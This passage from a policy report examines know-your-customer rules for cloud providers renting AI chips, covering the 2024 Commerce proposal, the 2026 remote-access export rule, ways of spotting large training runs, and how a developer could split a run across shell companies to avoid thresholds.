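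The main attraction of controlling rentals is that a provider can end one at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. Egan and Heim therefore oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they think would push those customers toward suppliers the United States can't observe. They also acknowledge that some small, specialized models raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons but would fall far below the threshold.

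### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much broader rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covered any US company that rents out processing, storage or networks, and set no minimum size for customers. It was based on two executive orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers and one from October 2023 about AI.

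Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, but verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% test as banks. Each provider could have chosen its own method, provided it led to a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity. A provider that couldn't verify someone could have refused the account or monitored it more closely, and would have needed a way for legitimate customers to correct a failed check. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same kind of program, and a provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that didn't.

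Providers decide whom to verify partly from what customers say about themselves, so a foreign hacker with an American address and a stolen American credit card might never face verification. The Department seems to have recognized this weakness, since it asked for comments on whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

The proposal would also have required providers to report whenever they knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer was training a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. The Department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, which might have set a threshold for computing power.

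A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practices to deter abuse. The exemption could have covered the whole company, one type of account or a particular foreign reseller. The proposal did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, so a customer could presumably have avoided the checks by signing up with one of them.

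The Department appears never to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but is based on a copy from March 2025. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page in FR Tracker's unofficial index of federal rules, shows no final version. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. US cloud providers therefore still seem to have no general duty to verify their foreign customers.

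### The 2026 rule on remote access

A narrower rule now covers rented chips outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if the sender knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such companies after receiving the chips.

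"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several linked data centers that operate as one.

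The license requirement therefore depends on both the customer's identity and the amount of computing power. It can also depend on how the customer uses that power, because the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online stores and social media companies use. A data center operator can look up where a customer is headquartered, but it would have to understand the customer's work to know whether the customer is using 2,000 chips to recommend products or to train a language model.

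Separately, the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian hospital group that wants its own chips for medical research must go through licensing because of its location, regardless of its conduct.

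### When renting was lawful

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced American chips in another country without breaking US export law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, cites official opinions from 2009 and 2014 that selling cloud computing power was not an export. A Chinese developer that openly rented chips in Malaysia was using a gap in the law. The new rule gives data centers that already provide such services 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

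By contrast, selling advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent already required a license, even if the company took delivery elsewhere. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Information has reported that his ties to Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Any of those sales that lacked a required license were also illegal under the old rules.

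To evade the rule now, a customer would have to hide its real parent, for example by renting through a Singapore company whose listed owner is a stand-in. A Singapore company that Chinese founders really own and run from Singapore, with no parent in China, might look almost the same to a data center, but the rule might not cover it. To tell the two apart, the data center has to trace who controls the company. Declining to ask doesn't protect it, because "knowledge" under US export rules includes both awareness that something is highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts.

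### Recognizing a training run from outside

A provider could instead look at how a customer uses its chips to try to tell whether the customer is training a large model. In a typical training run, thousands of chips process data at the same time and exchange results after each step. Traffic between the chips is heavy and regular, their power use rises and falls together, and the work continues day and night. A chatbot service usually divides its chips into small groups that answer separate requests, and its load tends to follow its users' waking hours.

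Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster a customer orders, how its chips are connected and how many chip-hours it uses. They leave network traffic patterns for future research. Their paper doesn't test a classifier, so it gives no detection or false positive rates for any of these signals.

Cloud providers that try to detect AI training from chip activity are likely to misclassify some workloads. A large weather simulation keeps many chips working in step, as training does, and a very popular chatbot can keep its chips busy around the clock. Reinforcement learning has features of both training and ordinary use, because the model writes many answers and then learns from the graded results.

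Screening for large training runs has a more favorable base rate than most other screening, because so few customers rent thousands of chips. Suppose a provider has 200 such customers, of whom 40 are training large models. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 36 of the 40 and 16 of the others, so about 69% of its flags would be correct. The provider could ask all 52 what they were doing. But training a large model is usually legal, and the chips behave the same way for a sanctioned company as for a university. The provider can use the classifier to decide whom to ask, but it needs a verified identity to know whether the customer is allowed to continue.

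Cloud providers often can't check what customers say about their work. Many promise not to look at it, and some offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. This hides the model, the code and the training data, but the provider can still see how many chips are running, for how long and how much electricity they use, and can measure the volume and timing of encrypted traffic. A customer could disguise those patterns by running pointless calculations between steps, but on 10,000 chips that would be expensive.

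### Splitting one training run

Suppose the KYC threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, and a developer wants to use 10,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second but in practice manages 40% of that. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 5,184,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

A single customer would trigger the 50% warning after about two weeks and reach the threshold on the 29th day. If the developer split the run into eight equal parts, each part would use 1,250 chips and reach only 26% of the threshold.

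| Arrangement | What a provider sees | What could reveal the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, one provider | A customer at twice the threshold | The provider's own chip-hour count |
| Eight shell companies, one provider | Eight customers at 26% each | Heavy traffic between "unrelated" customers, or shared owners and payments |
| One customer, eight providers | One correctly identified customer at 26% | Providers adding up chip-hours under the same name |
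| Eight shell companies, eight providers | One unfamiliar company at 26% | Providers comparing owners, payments, and traffic between their sites |

Identity checks work well in the third arrangement, but only if the providers share what they know. Competitors may hesitate to do so because of antitrust law, though Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cyber threats. They also suggest *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Many large companies use several clouds, so a common customer wouldn't be suspicious in itself. The providers would also have to share how much computing those customers use. Comparing company names finds nothing in the last arrangement.

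A split training run is also harder to carry out. Developers want all their chips in one cluster because the chips must exchange a lot of data, and connections between distant sites are slower. Training methods that need less communication would make this form of evasion more practical.

The 2026 rule sets a stricter size limit. With chips like the H100, each of the eight parts would score about 20 million, well above the limit of 12 million. The developer would need at least 14 parts to stay below the limit, and the rule counts linked data centers together. Enforcing the limit depends on the data centers knowing that their customer has a Chinese parent, so a convincing shell company would help the developer more than a smaller order.

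The Cloud Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). An office that received reports from every provider could add up the parts of a run split among them without revealing any provider's customers to its competitors. But a provider would have no reason to report an ordinary customer at 26% of the threshold.

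### The providers' objections

i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the Commerce Department's proposal was far too broad and that nothing in the record showed it would work. The complaint about breadth is well founded if the concern is AI training. The proposal covered content delivery networks and services that look up domain names, neither of which can train a large model. The Department chose a wide definition because hackers use many kinds of service, so the proposal's two aims called for quite different rules.

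*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that identity checks would divert money and staff from finding malicious activity and would probably not stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts. The second objection is stronger against checks on ordinary accounts than against checks on large training runs, because a thief might use a stolen account for a few days of hacking without the owner noticing, but the owner would notice a bill for 10,000 chips.

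On cost, the Department estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which the Department thought unlikely. Almost all of those resellers have 500 or fewer employees. The Department said that many providers already collected the required information, that each could design its own program, and that small resellers could adopt their supplier's. Egan and Heim's version would cost much less overall because it applies to a few customers of a few very large companies. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a $50,000 investigation of a customer training a similar model would add 0.1% to the cost of training.

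Commenters also worried that the rule might conflict with European and Californian privacy law. The Department answered that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It had dropped its plan to collect national identification numbers. It also proposed that providers restrict staff access to the records and keep them for two years after an account was closed or last used. Those limits would reduce the harm from a breach, but providers would still hold contact and payment details for every customer, including Americans the rule wasn't meant to target.

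Some companies feared losing foreign customers to foreign providers, particularly because the proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts from countries or people with a record of abuse. The Department answered that the Secretary would have to weigh the competitive damage first. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could lose customers if it acted alone, and they recommend agreeing on common rules with other countries that host many data centers. The 2026 rule also reduces the problem, because it applies to advanced American chips in foreign-owned data centers too. To avoid the rule, a restricted customer has to find a data center that uses other chips, or one whose operator doesn't check closely who is paying.
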